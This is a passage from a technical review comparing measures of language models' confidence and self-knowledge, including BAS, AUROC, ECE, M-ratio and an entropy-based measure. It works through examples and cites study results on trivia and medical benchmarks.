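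A natural baseline for BAS is a score that gives every question the model's average accuracy, $a$, and so contains no information about individual questions. Its expected BAS is $a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$, which is 0.020 for Llama on SimpleQA. Recalibrating Llama's stated confidence with isotonic regression cut its ECE from 68.1 to 1.5 percentage points and raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.024, so the recalibrated score is hardly more useful than the constant one. None of the other four recalibrated models beat its baseline by more than about 0.006.

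High BAS values also need to be compared with what a constant confidence score would achieve. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o had a BAS of 0.70, the same as this baseline. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.76 against a baseline of 0.72, so its confidence contained some useful information.

### Insight separated from skill

A model can have a high AUROC because it monitors itself well or because the task is easy for it. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) argues that AUROC does not distinguish these two causes and recommends a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception.

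The theory covers tasks with two possible responses. In one of their tasks, a model reads a sentence and decides whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. Let $H$ be the share of altered sentences that it calls altered and $F$ the share of intact ones that it calls altered. Its skill is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. With $H$ = 0.84 and $F$ = 0.16, $d'$ is about 2. A model inclined to call everything altered raises both shares, and in theory the bias cancels.

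Meta-$d'$ applies the same scale to confidence. It is the $d'$ at which an ideal observer, which uses all its evidence when rating its confidence, would produce the observed ratings. Metacognitive efficiency, or M-ratio, is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. A model with a $d'$ of 2 has an M-ratio of 0.6 if its confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers only as well as those of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.2. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) notes that M-ratio can exceed 1 when confidence draws on information that did not drive the original response.

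In the normal-curve model, skill strongly affects AUROC. An unbiased ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 gets 69% of responses right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. At a $d'$ of 2, the figures are 84% and 0.80. Both observers have an M-ratio of 1, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from skill.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each. All the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1. On the task of telling spoken from written sentences, DeepSeek had the highest $d'$, but its M-ratio was 0.21 below GPT-5's. On the missing-"the" task, GPT-5's $d'$ was more than twice that of either other model, but its lead in M-ratio was too uncertain to count as a practical difference. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that M-ratio isn't fully independent of skill or boldness.

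Open questions cause a bigger problem, because the model chooses among countless possible answers. The March version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applied M-ratio to open trivia and reported that it ranked four models in the reverse order of AUROC. Cacioli has since withdrawn this result. Without a two-choice response, both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ came from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio towards 1. The remaining differences in the ratio mostly reflected how widely confidence was spread for right and wrong answers.

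The current version, from July 2026, uses the information that confidence $C$ provides about correctness $Y$, as a fraction of the total uncertainty about correctness:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H$ is now the entropy. In the ten invented answers, half are right, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Within each of the two bins, the answers split four to one, which leaves 0.72 bits. The measure is therefore 0.28, and it is the same for the bolder scores because the bins contain the same answers. Small samples inflate it, so Cacioli subtracts the average obtained by shuffling confidence against correctness. For ten answers in two bins that average is 0.09, leaving 0.19. About one shuffle in five does at least as well as the real data, so ten answers can't show that the score is informative.

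Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, using average token probability as the confidence score. The gain in the last column is how much accuracy rises when only the most confident half of the answers are accepted.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Meta-$I_{2r}$ | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 58.4 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 24.4 |
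| Mistral 7B | 56.0 | 0.792 | 0.206 | not stated |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 17.4 |

Cacioli reports that the new measure puts the four models in the correct order of gain. That would happen by chance one time in 24, and AUROC gives the same order, so the result is no reason to replace AUROC. The raw gain also favours less accurate models, which have more errors to remove. With a perfect ranking of its answers, the base model would have gained 47.8 points and the instruct model 41.6. The instruct model achieved 59% of its possible gain and the base model 55%.

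Unlike M-ratio, the new measure corrects only for the overall rate of right answers. It doesn't show whether a model's confidence makes full use of what the model knows, because open questions provide no separate measure of that knowledge. The average also hides large differences between subjects. Gemma's value was 0.08 in science and technology and 0.28 in pop culture, so a gate built on its confidence would be much less useful for science questions.

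Grading errors can distort all these measures. In an earlier version, the grading software missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because they were inside longer sentences. Correcting this moved Mistral from first to third on the information measure and removed a reported inverse relationship between accuracy and self-knowledge.

### The payoff of skipping a question

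As tested, BAS and expected tool-calling utility assign a payoff of 0 to a skipped question. That suits a system that can only answer or stay silent. If a system can instead search or call a larger model, the payoff of skipping depends on whether that help succeeds.

In the hundred invented questions, score 2, which merges types B and C, led to better search decisions than score 1 at 20 searches. Yet score 1 has the higher BAS, 0.351 against 0.348. Reweighting the thresholds wouldn't put score 2 ahead. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, and score 1 differs only in keeping B and C separate, so by Schervish's result score 2 can't beat it on any proper scoring rule. Score 2 can't beat it on meta-$I_{2r}$ either, because merging groups never adds information.

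The general form of the tool-calling payoff can represent help. Let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and suppose that help repairs a share $r$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones. Skipping a wrong answer is then worth $r$ on average, and skipping a right one is worth $1-s$. Putting these into the formula for $\tau$ gives

$$\tau = \frac{r}{(1-(1-s)) + r} = \frac{r}{r+s},$$

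the threshold derived earlier for the 35-method comparison. This works if $r$ and $s$ are the same for every question. If they aren't, the payoffs have to vary by question, and Subramani and colleagues note that ideally theirs would depend on the particular tool and its inputs. Paired answers, recorded with and without help, would supply those payoffs.

### Which test measures self-knowledge?

Researchers who want to know whether a model recognises its own errors have good reason to use intrinsic measures, because downstream gain also depends on the search engine, the second model and the prices, which are not properties of the model under test. For example, a perfect score produced a far larger gain when the second model's errors were independent of the first's than when the two models mostly made the same errors.

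An experiment can hold the help constant by testing every score on the same recorded answers with the same number of calls, so that only the score can cause a difference in accuracy. A random gate and an oracle gate give the reference points. Repeating the comparison at several prices shows whether the ranking of scores depends on price, as it did for the tool calls. These controls make downstream tests fair, but the tests still don't measure self-knowledge, since score 2 made the better gate while containing less information about the model's errors.

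Advocates of downstream tests object that a high AUROC may show only that the score identifies hard questions, as semantic entropy probably did on artificial arithmetic. They add that a score has little value if no gate can use it, even if it does well on other tests. Llama's recalibrated confidence on SimpleQA, for example, had an ECE of 1.5 points but almost no advantage over a constant score.

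Question difficulty is a problem for both AUROC and downstream tests, because a gate can also improve decisions by spotting hard questions, as Marina and colleagues' question-only gates suggest. Both kinds of test therefore need a difficulty baseline. A stricter check would test whether a second model's score predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model's own score does. If it did, the first model's score would contain little that was specific to that model.

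A failed downstream test counts against a score's usefulness only if there was enough headroom to detect an improvement, and the arithmetic experiment did not have enough. Reporting the headroom beside the AUROC and the gain would let readers see whether the score was poor or the help left no room for a score to improve the results.
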